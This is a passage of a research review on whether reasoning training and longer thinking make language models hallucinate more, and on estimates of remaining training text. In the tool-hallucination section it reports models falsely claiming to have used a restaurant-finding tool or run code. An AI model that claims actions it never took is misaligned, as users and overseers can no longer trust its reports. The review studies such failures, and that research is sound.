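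It is less clear that this also explains the difference between o3 and o1, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed how it scored abstentions when training either model. GPT-5-mini, which is also a reasoning model, shows that training a model to reason doesn't have to make it guess constantly.

The incentive also has to carry over from one subject to another. Ravikumar argues that a model rewarded only for producing numbers on mathematics problems learns to answer questions in general, including ones it should decline. But a model could learn never to give up on an equation and still admit that it doesn't know a stranger's birthday, and the mathematical theory doesn't establish which happens.

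If the habit does carry over, the newspaper was right to connect reinforcement learning with factual errors but wrong to attribute them to forgetting. A developer with unlimited human-written text would get the same result if they used the same scoring.

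## Experiments that change the training and count the errors

A reward that gives nothing for "I don't know" may teach a model to guess. If so, training on that reward should make the model decline fewer questions, and changing the reward or the questions should reverse the effect. Researchers can test both predictions on small open models, where they control the starting point, the data and the scoring.

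### Mathematics training and unanswerable questions

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models for 200 steps with reinforcement learning on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. Three were from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and the fourth was Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. A correct answer scored 1 and anything else scored 0. Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer, but that reply also scored 0.

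The team then tested the models on questions that cannot be answered. One set contained 600 mathematical word problems, another had 1,032 factual questions such as where all the aliens are located, and a third had 246 competition problems with something essential missing or wrong. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30% of the word problems before training and 8% afterwards. The other models also declined less often on every set after training, usually 1% of the time or less.

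To reverse the effect, the team had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite solvable problems so that they no longer had an answer. For instance, a problem about subsets of the numbers from 1 to 2015 became one about subsets of "some positive integers". On these altered problems, "I don't know" scored 1 and any other response scored 0. The table gives the share of unanswerable questions each model declined after ordinary training, and after training in which altered problems replaced a tenth of the data:

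| | Word problems | Factual questions | Competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 1% → 73% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 2% → 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 0% → 75% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 0% → 1% |

The smallest model changed little at this proportion, but it declined about 90% of unanswerable questions when altered problems made up 30% of its training data.

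The repair lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy by 0 to 7 points on five tests of solvable problems. The 7-point drop was on a test with only 40 problems, so it amounts to fewer than three problems. On GSM8K, a set of 1,320 school mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 90% to 85%.

Altering a tenth of the training problems is enough to change which response earns the most reward. Suppose a model can't tell altered problems from intact ones and solves an intact one with probability q. Answering earns 0.9q on average and declining earns 0.1, so declining earns more whenever q is below about 11%. If half the problems are altered, declining earns more unless the model is certain to solve an intact one. The real models could often tell the difference, but with half the data altered, average accuracy on solvable problems still fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for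 Llama. The published scores don't show how much of that loss came from declining solvable problems rather than answering them incorrectly. The models probably declined some needlessly, because about 13% of the alterations that the researchers checked by hand had failed, often because the problem still had an answer.

The result on factual questions is the most surprising, since the altered problems were all mathematical. It is also the hardest to interpret, because all five tests of solvable problems were mathematical too. The experiment therefore doesn't show how the retrained models would respond to an ordinary factual question. A model that had learned to say "I don't know" to everything except mathematics would also score close to 100%.

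The question of where aliens are has no known answer, whereas a stranger's birthday has one that the model may or may not have learned. The reward still gave zero for declining a solvable problem, however hard. It therefore trained the models mainly to spot defective questions, which is a different skill from recognising gaps in their own knowledge.

The scoring may also exaggerate the original fall in refusals. Shi and colleagues counted a response as a refusal only if its final answer was the exact phrase "I don't know", so a model that explained in other words what was missing got no credit.

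### Inventing tools

Many language models can call tools, outside programs such as a search engine or a calculator. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) wrote requests that each need one of 296 tools, then gave the model either no tools or only an irrelevant one. The model should say that it doesn't have the tool it needs. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct claimed to have used a restaurant-finding tool and gave a restaurant's address as "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA". Transluce found that o3 made similar claims about running code.

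The team used GRPO to train this Qwen model on GSM8K, whose problems don't involve tools. Yet as the model got better at mathematics, it invented or misused tools more often. This increase, which the paper shows only in a chart, fits Ravikumar's suggestion that the habit of always answering carries over from mathematics.

Another experiment from the same paper suggests that the reward isn't the whole explanation. Yin and colleagues trained the same starting model to use tools, once with a requirement to reason before acting and once without. The data, reward and training settings were the same:

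| | Tool hallucination with no tools | Tool hallucination with only an irrelevant tool | Score on the tool-use task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained with reasoning | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |

Every training task came with the tools needed to solve it, so declining earned no reward in either version. This can't by itself explain why one version hallucinated tools more than twice as often as the other.

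The version that reasoned also learned the task better, which complicates the comparison. Its score rose by 0.23, against 0.06 for the version without reasoning. If tool hallucination had risen in proportion to the score, it would have reached about 60%, not 90%. There is no strong reason to expect the two to rise in exact proportion, but this rough calculation suggests that better learning explains some of the gap, and reasoning some of the rest. The paper gives only one result for each version, so it is hard to know how much the figures would vary if the team repeated the training.

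Yin and colleagues also looked for damage inside the models by measuring how similar internal activity was before and after training, with 1 meaning identical. After the training on school mathematics, similarity stayed above 0.9 on mathematics problems but fell below 0.75 on tool requests in the early and middle layers. This looks like the forgetting that the newspaper described.

The model trained to reason about tools doesn't fit that account. Its similarity fell to about 0.87 in the early layers on both tool tasks and mathematics, so its handling of tools had not changed unusually much. Yet when it had no tools, it hallucinated them nine times in ten. It had become worse at recognizing that it had none, even though its score on a separate test of tool use rose from 13.6% to 23.5%. Its scores on two tests of following instructions fell by less than three points.

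Adding a line to the prompt that forbade the use of missing tools lowered the hallucination rate only from 90.2% to 87.5%. Further training on pairs of honest and dishonest responses brought it down to 55.8%, but the score on the tool-use task dropped from 0.45 to 0.34. Yin and colleagues conclude that reducing this kind of hallucination unavoidably makes a model less useful. Two attempted remedies are weak evidence for "unavoidably", particularly as Shi's team restored refusals with a much smaller loss of performance by changing the training data. Neither team tried the equivalent change here, which would be to include tasks with missing tools in the original reinforcement learning.

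### Rewarding true statements in the working

Li and Ng designed factuality-aware step-wise policy optimization (FSPO) to stop training from reinforcing false statements inside correct solutions. They applied it to two versions of Qwen2.5-7B and to Llama 3.1 8B, using 8,000 mathematics problems and 2,000 questions that require combining facts from Wikipedia.

The mathematics problems kept the ordinary score. For the factual questions, Vectara's detection model compared each sentence of the working with the relevant Wikipedia passages. A sentence scored 1 if the passages supported it, −1 if they contradicted it and 0 if they did neither:

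reward = answer score + average sentence score

A correct answer with four sentences of working scores 1.25 (1 + 0.25) if the passages support two of the sentences and contradict one. A wrong answer with four supported sentences scores 1, while a correct answer with two contradicted sentences and two neutral ones scores only 0.5, so supported working can outweigh a correct answer. A bare "I don't know" would presumably count as neutral and score 0, which is better than a wrong answer that contradicts the passages.

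FSPO also changes how GRPO uses the score. GRPO normally gives every token in an answer the same advantage, but FSPO reverses the sign for contradicted sentences in a correct answer and supported sentences in an unsuccessful one. For example, if a correct solution has an advantage of +1.73, a contradicted sentence inside it gets −1.73. Training then makes the contradicted sentences less likely and the supported ones more likely.

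All three models improved on both mathematics and truthfulness. The figures are correct or truthful answers, before and after training:

| | MATH-500 (mathematics) | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.7% → 75.5% | 38.2% → 58.4% | 48.0% → 83.0% | 39.5% → 52.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 51.6% → 74.7% | 36.7% → 54.0% | 38.4% → 64.7% | 32.0% → 50.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 33.1% → 68.3% | 26.4% → 41.1% | 36.7% → 67.1% | 12.2% → 42.0% |

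These gains reflect both the new reward and the extra training and data. To isolate the reward's effect, Li and Ng also trained Qwen2.5-7B on the same mixture with ordinary GRPO. FSPO did better than GRPO on both MATH-500 and HaluEval, though they published that comparison only as a chart. The new reward did not visibly reduce mathematics performance, but using 8,000 factual questions instead of 2,000 lowered the mathematics score without improving HaluEval.

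The HaluEval score of 83% calls for caution because OpenAI's o1, a far more capable model, scored 70.2%. Training on two thousand questions can't have given a small model more knowledge than o1. The training more likely made it better at choosing between two candidate answers.

### Rewarding true statements in long answers

Li and Ng had Wikipedia passages to check each sentence against. A biography or an explanation comes with no such key, so Chen and colleagues turned to the automated checker from their tests of R1 and QwQ-32B. The standard version took about two minutes per answer, too slow for reinforcement learning, and the team got this down to under five seconds. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 3,000 examples of long reasoning about facts, then gave it reinforcement learning on 4,000 prompts that another model had written. For an answer with T claims, of which the checker supports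 F:

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × W

- F/(T + 1) is roughly the share of claims that are supported.
- log(1 + F) rewards detail, with less extra credit for each additional fact.
- W is 1 if a judging model prefers the answer to the starting model's answer, and 0 if it doesn't.
- λ and μ set how much detail and preference count.

Chen and colleagues expected trouble from using factuality alone, because giving one true fact is much easier than giving fifty. They also saw answers drift off the subject. When they asked an early version of their model who Leon Wildes was, it said he was an immigration attorney and then listed correct facts about immigration law.

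These are the results for different versions of the reward, averaged over six sets of prompts:

| Reward | Share of claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | How often GPT-4o preferred it to the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | |
| Factuality only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Factuality and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
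| Factuality and preference | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

In the team's main result, training for factuality and preference, with no weight on detail, reduced the share of unsupported claims by 23.1 points. When training also gave a low weight to detail, the reduction was 22.1 points and the answers were somewhat fuller.

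In this comparison, supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0 per answer with the factuality score alone, but GPT-4o's preference for the answers was lower because they included irrelevant facts. The team added 1 to the score's denominator to avoid dividing by zero. This may also have helped increase the number of supported claims, since a single true claim earns 0.5, while fifty true claims earn 0.98.

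Adding a claim raises the formula's first term, on average, only if the claim's chance of being right exceeds the current value of F/(T + 1). A model whose answer already scores 0.68 should therefore leave out any detail it is less than 68% sure of. The threshold for the first claim is zero, because an empty answer scores zero. This reward therefore trains a model to leave out doubtful details but gives it almost no reason to decline a question altogether.

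The winning version made more true claims than the starting model and half as many unsupported ones, and it reasoned at length before answering. Reinforcement learning on long chains of thought can therefore reduce hallucinations when the score depends on facts. Chen and colleagues didn't measure how the training affected the model's mathematics. They also trained and tested with versions of the same checker, without human verification, so the model may have learned some of the checker's quirks. The checker still found support for only 47.1% of the claims in the trained model's biographies.

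### Rewarding honest confidence and abstention

A reward can also depend on whether a model knows how likely it is to be right. Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence q between 0 and 1 with each answer. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then:

reward = c − (q − c)²

The subtracted part is the Brier score, a standard way to grade weather forecasts. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model gives its confidence as q, the average reward is p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q². This is highest when q equals p, where it is p². For a guess with a 30% chance of being right, the average reward is 0.09 if the model gives its confidence as 30%, and −0.4 if it gives 100%.

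Because p² rises with p, the model still does best by giving its most likely answer. Reporting confidence honestly therefore doesn't have to reduce accuracy. But the user still receives guesses with low confidence scores, and somebody has to decide which scores are too low to trust.

TruthRL, a method from 2025, scores a right answer 1, "I don't know" 0 and a wrong answer −1, so guessing raises the expected score only when the guess has a better than 50% chance of being right. By design, this lowers accuracy. If a model abandons 100 guesses that each had a 30% chance, it gives up about 30 right answers and avoids about 70 wrong ones. *Abstain-R1* (Zhai, Liang and Kang, 2026) also trains models to give a clarification after they refuse. Ravikumar expects such methods to remain isolated until the main leaderboards change their scoring.

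### The audit of 58 sources

Whether these experiments support the newspaper's account depends on what would count as proof. Yu and colleagues set out an explicit test for a comparison between a model that received some change and a control that didn't:

ΔR > δ_R and ΔF < −δ_F

ΔR is the difference in reasoning ability and ΔF is the difference in factual reliability, both measured so that higher is better. The two δ values are the smallest gain and loss that would matter, and experimenters must choose them beforehand. The results must be precise enough to rule out smaller effects. In a training experiment, they must start both models from the same point, keep all training choices the same except the one being tested, and use the same questions and graders.

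The team applied this test to 34 of the 312 sources in its collection and to 24 more found through further searches, covering work available by the end of August 2026. None passed, even after the team dropped the requirements about thresholds and statistical precision, so untidy reporting isn't the only obstacle. FSPO, for example, fails because it changes reasoning and factuality training together.

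The survey also cites the experiments by Shi's and Yin's teams, but its table of leading candidates includes neither. Ordinary mathematics training made Shi's models decline fewer unanswerable questions, but declining such questions is only one part of factual reliability. The study didn't count false answers to answerable factual questions.

Shi's cleaner comparison is between training with and without the altered problems. Leaving them out raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K from 85% to 90% and cut its refusals of unanswerable word problems from 85% to 8%. The five-point gain doesn't establish that the model reasoned any better, because accuracy also rises when a model stops refusing problems it could have solved.

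Yin's experiment with and without reasoning comes closer. With the data and reward held fixed, one specified change raised the tool-use score from 0.28 to 0.45 and tool hallucination from 41.4% to 90.2%. It falls short because its score measures success with tools rather than reasoning separately, and Yu and colleagues treat calling a missing tool as a failure of action, not of factual accuracy.

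The test is fair for the newspaper's claim that models got better at mathematics at the expense of facts. Supporting that claim requires showing that mathematics improved, that factual accuracy fell, and that the two changes are causally linked. The test is stricter than necessary for deciding whether a common kind of training makes models more likely to make things up, since that could be true even if their reasoning didn't improve. The distinction between actions and facts is also doubtful in Yin's examples. If someone asks for a restaurant's address and gets one in Foodville, the answer is false however the model produced it.

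The experiments suggest that training a model only on answerable problems can make it worse at recognising when to decline. They provide little evidence of forgetting, because none of them measured how many ordinary facts a model could recall before and after training on mathematics alone. Yu and colleagues say that failing their test doesn't show that reasoning training is harmless.

They also describe the experiment that would help most. Researchers would start several copies of one model from the same point, assign them different rewards at random, keep everything else the same and repeat each run. Graders would then count false answers, useful answers and needless refusals on the same questions. Shi's team needed about 150 processor-hours to train each of its larger models, so five runs for each of three rewards would take about 2,250 processor-hours, or roughly twelve days on the single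 eight-processor machine the team used.

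## Experiments that vary how long a model thinks

Researchers can test the effect of thinking without retraining a model. They can ask a finished model the same questions while varying how much chain of thought it writes before answering. The model's weights stay the same, so any extra errors can't come from forgotten facts. These experiments are most relevant to the newspaper's other suggestion, that a model can make a mistake at any step and the mistakes add up.

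### The argument that errors compound

Suppose a chain of thought has 50 steps and each is right with probability 0.98. The chance that all 50 are right is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. For 100 steps it is 13%. If the model checks its work and repairs nine errors in ten, each step is wrong only 0.2% of the time, and the 50-step chain is right about 90% of the time.

This sum assumes that the steps are independent and that the answer depends on every one of them. In real chains, one misreading can produce ten wrong steps in a row, and errors that cluster like this spoil fewer chains than the same number spread evenly. Much of a chain also consists of checks, second attempts and dead ends, and a mistake in a dead end does no harm once the model abandons it. Yu and colleagues point out that a longer chain gives a model more chances to correct errors as well as to make them, and they rate the evidence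 that errors accumulate as limited or mixed. However, a repair rate of nine in ten may be too high. Hu and colleagues cite research in which models that reflected on an answer rarely changed it.

If the sum describes factual questions, longer thinking should turn right answers into wrong ones.

### More thinking on factual questions

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, varied how long 14 reasoning models thought, from GPT-5 to small distilled versions of R1. They used 800 questions from SimpleQA, 600 from a set that reflects what people commonly look up, and 824 from FRAMES, whose questions combine several facts (for example, which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died). The models had no search tool. The team adjusted the reasoning effort setting or token budget for models that had one, and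 for the others added the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop thinking.

More thinking rarely improved accuracy. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at low, but its accuracy barely changed. The hallucination rate, defined here as the share of all questions answered wrongly, often rose. On SimpleQA it rose by 9 points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model with publicly available weights. It fell for two models, by 4 points for Grok-3 mini and more than 12 for a distilled R1.

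These changes mostly reflected how willing the models were to answer. Of the new errors that gpt-oss-20b made on SimpleQA at high effort, 95% were on questions it had declined at low effort. In 93% of the cases where Grok-3 mini stopped giving a wrong answer, it declined the question instead. Compounding would have turned correct answers into wrong ones, but only 5% of gpt-oss-20b's new errors were of that kind.

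SimpleQA is so hard, though, that a small model gets few answers right, which leaves few that thinking could make wrong. On the easier TriviaQA, *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* counts the answers that changed when thinking was switched on. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, 11.7% of all answers went from wrong to right and 7.5% went from right to wrong. That 7.5% is about one in seven of the answers that had been right. The gains outnumbered the losses at all five model sizes tested. Some answers would also change if the model were asked again in the same mode, so thinking may not have caused all of the losses.

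Zhao and colleagues describe something like confirmation bias to explain why a model that thinks for longer would decline to answer less often. In one chain, gpt-oss-20b invented support for a wrong date as it moved from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005". This resembles the repeated flawed reasoning that Yao's team found. On SimpleQA, the wrong answer first appeared 46% of the way through the average low-effort chain and 17% of the way through the average high-effort chain. The high-effort chains were over eight times as long, so the wrong answer came roughly three times later in tokens. The model used most of the extra length on an answer it had already proposed.

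Sometimes, though, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined to answer at its lowest budget because it ran out of tokens before it had finished thinking. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026), which tests models on numerical estimates, reports an extreme case. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, a DeepSeek reasoning model used up its allowance and gave no valid response 89% of the time. It scored better on the few questions it did answer because those tended to be easier. A low error rate at low effort can therefore result from a model being cut off, and doesn't show that the model recognised what it didn't know.

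### What thinking can't supply

Zhao and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect little from extra thinking without search. Everything the model writes comes from its fixed weights, so no amount of writing can add information about the right answer that the weights don't contain. If a question has m equally likely answers, then:

error rate ≥ 1 − (I + log 2)/log m

Here I is the information the weights hold about the answer, and declining counts as an error. For a birthday that never appeared in training, I is zero and m is 365, so the model must fail at least 88% of the time, however long it thinks. The bound is loose, since the true minimum is 364/365. The formula limits accuracy but doesn't predict whether the model will guess or decline.

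Thinking longer can help when a model can search, because it can then bring in new evidence. On 200 questions designed to need difficult searches, more thinking raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy from 41% to 53% and cut its hallucination rate from 17% to 8%. Without search, nearly 20 times as much thinking left accuracy unchanged and raised the hallucination rate by more than 10 percentage points.

Running several separate chains, each started without the mistakes of the last, had a different effect from lengthening one chain. When the team asked GPT-5 mini each question 15 times and took the majority answer, its hallucination rate fell by 8 points, mainly because it declined to answer more often.

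### Thinking as a way to recall facts

The results so far compare more thinking with less. Comparing some thinking with none gives a more favourable picture. These are the SimpleQA results from Zhao and colleagues, with thinking off and then at a low setting. The last column follows from the other two:

| | Right | Wrong | Wrong answers as a share of attempted questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% → 41.4% | 24.5% → 14.9% | 55% → 26% |
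| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% → 22.1% | 82.4% → 40.6% | 85% → 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% → 22.4% | 29.1% → 48.1% | 70% → 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% → 25.9% | 37.5% → 46.3% | 62% → 64% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% → 3.3% | 77.1% → 30.0% | 95% → 90% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0% → 3.4% | 48.6% → 33.1% | 92% → 91% |

GPT-5 answered more questions with thinking on and still made fewer errors, so thinking let it recall facts that it otherwise couldn't. Gemini gave many more false answers with thinking on, but only because it attempted more questions, and its answers were about as reliable as they were without thinking.

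Surprisingly, thinking can help a model answer a question such as who was the tenth king of Nepal, which has no steps to work through. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Thinking to Recall* with two Gemini 2.5 models and Qwen3-32B. They asked each question up to 100 times and measured the share of questions that got at least one right answer. Thinking raised that share for every model on both question sets, and in some cases nearly doubled it.

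They found two causes using Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of which is the extra computation. When they replaced the model's chain of thought with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy on a cleaned-up SimpleQA still rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. Filler stopped helping beyond about 2,000 tokens and then made results worse. Because filler contains no claims that could be wrong, a fall in accuracy with length doesn't prove that mistakes have accumulated.

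The other cause is that recalling related facts makes the answer easier to reach. Gemini misnamed the tenth king of Nepal without thinking, but got him right when it thought first and listed the kings in order. It also got him right with thinking off when the team gave it the facts from its earlier reasoning, with the answer removed.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) measured how many facts models store but can't recall. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the passage leading up to it. They counted it as known if the model could also answer four separate questions about it, two of them in reverse. Leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall about a quarter to a third of all the facts without thinking, and 11–12% with thinking.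 In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that were stored but that the models couldn't recall without thinking, and at most a fifth of those that weren't stored.

This matters for the claim that mathematics training makes models forget. A model may answer wrongly because it has lost a fact or only because the fact has become harder to retrieve, and a test of recall before and after training would have to distinguish the two. Models may also be poor at thinking about factual questions because their training concentrated on other things. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models don't do their best thinking about such questions by default, and that reinforcement learning can improve it.

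### Chains that contain a wrong fact

A model that recalls related facts can also invent them. Gekhman and colleagues checked the facts in Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning chains using the same model with web search. On the cleaned-up SimpleQA, 41.4% of chains with only correct facts ended in a right answer, compared with 26.4% of chains with at least one wrong fact. On a set of simpler questions about people, places and works, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

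More than a quarter of the flawed chains of reasoning still led to a correct answer, and more than half of the flawless SimpleQA chains did not. These results contradict the compounding calculation's assumption that every flawed chain fails and every flawless one succeeds.

These figures also don't show that wrong facts caused the wrong answers, because hard questions produce more of both. To allow for this, the team compared chains with and without wrong facts on the same question and plotted one group's success rate against the other's. If wrong facts made no difference, the points should follow a line with a slope of 1. The slopes were 0.84 and 0.86, which suggests a much smaller gap than the overall percentages do. Some of that gap may also be noise, because some rates came from as few as ten chains, and imprecise rates flatten a fitted line.

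A gap on the same question is still a correlation. Yu and colleagues note that the researchers sorted chains the model had already written and never inserted a wrong fact. A bad start to an attempt might lead to both a false detail and a false answer, without either causing the other. A direct test would replace one true statement in a chain with a false one, let the model finish, and compare the answers.

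### Tasks where longer thinking does harm

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, set out to build tasks on which longer thinking lowers accuracy. In one, the model reads that you have an apple and an orange, along with some irrelevant probabilities, and must work out how many fruits you have. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 got nearly every question right with no thinking and about 85–90% right with long thinking. In its written reasoning, it kept returning to the irrelevant numbers. In another task, on predicting students' grades, longer thinking led some models to put less weight on hours of study and more on sleep and stress. A few worked examples in the prompt largely corrected this.

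In the most dramatic result, the accuracy of DeepSeek's R1 fell from 70% to 30% on the fruit questions with the most distractions. But the researchers got that figure without controlling how long R1 reasoned. They collected five answers to each question and sorted them from shortest to longest, so a long chain may be a sign that the model was already going wrong. When they set the length themselves, R1's accuracy didn't fall this way, though Claude's fell under both methods. Longer thinking did no harm on standard arithmetic tests. The study shows that extra thinking can lead a model to wrong answers, but it tested attention and inference, so it provides little evidence about recalling facts.

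Newer models show a similar mixture. *HalluWorld* asks about grid worlds and chess positions that the model can read in the prompt. These are the shares of wrong answers with thinking off and on:

| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Grid world: reading what is there | 2.8% → 1.1% | 3.7% → 1.7% |
| Grid world: working out causes and effects | 19.7% → 24.0% | 20.1% → 25.2% |
| Chess | 39.7% → 19.8% | 33.3% → 24.7% |

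Thinking hurt performance on only one of these tasks, predicting the effects of an action, perhaps because it gives a model room to invent intermediate events. On questions about long records of computer commands, thinking raised GPT-5.5's accuracy from 86.4% to 94.9%. But at three of the four effort settings, the model was worse at recognising when the record didn't contain the answer than it was with no thinking.

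More effort can also help only up to a point. In *MemoReason* (2026), gpt-oss-20b answered 90.8% of reasoning questions about real facts correctly at low effort, 94.3% at medium and 92.7% at high.

### Finding the error in a chain

A wrong answer at the end of a long chain of thought can sometimes, but not always, be traced to a single faulty step. Yu and colleagues describe a chain in which a model gave the remainder of 1,024 divided by 33 as 29 instead of 1, then used that number in later calculations that led to its wrong answer. In another of their examples, a model made a logical error at step 8, but its final answer contradicted correct conclusions it had reached earlier, so correcting step 8 would not have removed the contradiction.

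A chain of thought is text that the model generates, and it does not necessarily record how the model reached its answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked when the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. It answered 2019 without thinking and 2018, the correct year, with thinking. Its chain only restated the question and planned a web search that the model couldn't carry out. Gekhman and colleagues got the same correct answer when they replaced the chain with filler of similar length. The chain never stated the year, so if the answer had been wrong, the error would not have appeared in any of its steps.

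To show that a particular reasoning step caused an answer, researchers have to change the step and see whether the answer changes. Outsiders often can't do this with commercial models, because some companies hide the model's reasoning or show only a summary of it.

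## Estimates of how much human-written text is left

The newspaper's third link is the claim that companies had used up nearly all the English text on the internet. The best-known estimates of how much text is left come from the research group Epoch AI. In *Will we run out of data?* (2022), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues forecast that developers would exhaust high-quality text by 2024. In a 2024 revision with the same title, they estimate the usable stock of public text at about 300 trillion tokens and expect models to use all of it between 2026 and 2032 if trends continue.

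### How Epoch counts the text

The count starts with Google's index, which stands in for the part of the web that search engines can reach. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that it holds 250 billion pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes:

250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

A simulation that allows for uncertainty in each of its inputs gives a median estimate of 510 trillion tokens of text on the indexed web, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Common Crawl, the free archive of web pages that most open training sets are built from, has about 130 trillion.

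Much of that text is too poor to train on. In one filtering experiment the team cites, a model did best when trained on only the top tenth of the raw text. Other filters throw away much less, so the team assumes that developers can use between 10% and 40% of web text after removing duplicates.

The last adjustment raises the estimate, because developers can train on the same text more than once. The team counts this as extra supply, up to a limit of five times. For example, keeping 20% of 510 trillion tokens and counting them three times gives 306 trillion. People who see only the headline figure can easily miss that only about 100 trillion of those tokens are distinct.

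Epoch AI's summary of the paper gives a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens for the final stock. According to the summary, the 2022 forecast was very inaccurate because the team had assumed that about half of all good text came from books, papers and other curated sources, which gave a total of only 10 trillion tokens. Later work found that carefully filtered web pages could be better training data than curated text, and that repeating text in training did little harm.

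### Whether training sets grew as forecast

Villalobos and colleagues forecast when the text would run out by averaging two projections. For one, they extended the historical growth of training sets, about 2.4-fold a year, from a typical large set of 10 trillion tokens. For the other, they estimated how much computing power developers will have and assumed that developers would divide it efficiently between a bigger model and more text. Their median date for using all the text is 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032.

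Many developers train smaller models on more text than is efficient, because small models are cheaper to run. If they trained each model on five times the efficient number of tokens per parameter, Epoch's estimate of when human-written text will run out would move to 2027. At a hundred times, it would have been 2025.

None of the ten analyses that Epoch AI lists in its *Data Insights* from mid-September to mid-November 2026 revises the June 2024 estimate. According to a separate Epoch AI page, language models' training sets are growing 3.7-fold a year, faster than the 2.4-fold given in the paper.

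Meta used 15 trillion tokens to train Llama 3 in April 2024. If training sets grew from there by 2.7-fold a year, which is between the two rates, they would reach about 40 trillion tokens after one year, 109 trillion after two and 295 trillion after three. A single model would then use the whole stock by spring 2027.

The table compares that path with sizes developers have disclosed. These sizes come from Epoch's page, the *Synthetic pretraining tracker* (a list of open-weight models last updated in February 2026), and two technical reports, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026).

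| Model | Date | Disclosed tokens | Tokens at 2.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 15 trillion | 15 trillion |
| Qwen2.5 | September 2024 | 18 trillion | 23 trillion |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 40 trillion | 40 trillion |
| Qwen3 | April 2025 | 36 trillion | 40 trillion |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 28.5 trillion | 93 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | by June 2026 | 33 trillion | about 130 trillion |
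| MAI-Thinking-1 | June 2026 | 30 trillion | about 130 trillion |

Disclosed training sets kept up with the trend for a year and then stopped growing. By mid-2026 they were about a quarter of the size it implied. If the largest sets are still around 35 trillion tokens, they would take more than two years to reach 300 trillion even if 2.7-fold annual growth resumed at once.

The training-set sizes aren't perfectly comparable. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model trained on 12.5 trillion tokens. The same text would come to more than 15 trillion if the developer had split it into tokens the way other models do. Epoch's page lists Llama 4 Scout at 30 trillion tokens rather than 40. It also lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at 150 trillion, but that number was probably calculated from the model's estimated computing power rather than disclosed by OpenAI.

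A bigger gap in the evidence is that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of their main training sets. Their models could have followed the trend while open models fell behind. Even developers of open models say little about what their training sets contain. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documents for 27 releases of models with downloadable weights. Developers disclosed the amount of data for 23 of them, but gave an adequate breakdown by language for only two and by subject for none.

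The size of a training set doesn't show how much human text it contains. Arcee AI trained *Trinity Large* on 17 trillion tokens, and its data supplier generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for the set.

### All text, good text and text that still pays

People who say AI has run out of data may mean that developers have used all the text there is, that they have used all the good text, or that more text would no longer improve a model much. Each claim needs different evidence.

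The first claim is false for every training set in the table. A set of 33 trillion tokens is about 6% of Epoch's estimate for the indexed web. Private text adds far more, with social platforms and messaging apps each holding about a quadrillion tokens by Epoch's estimate.

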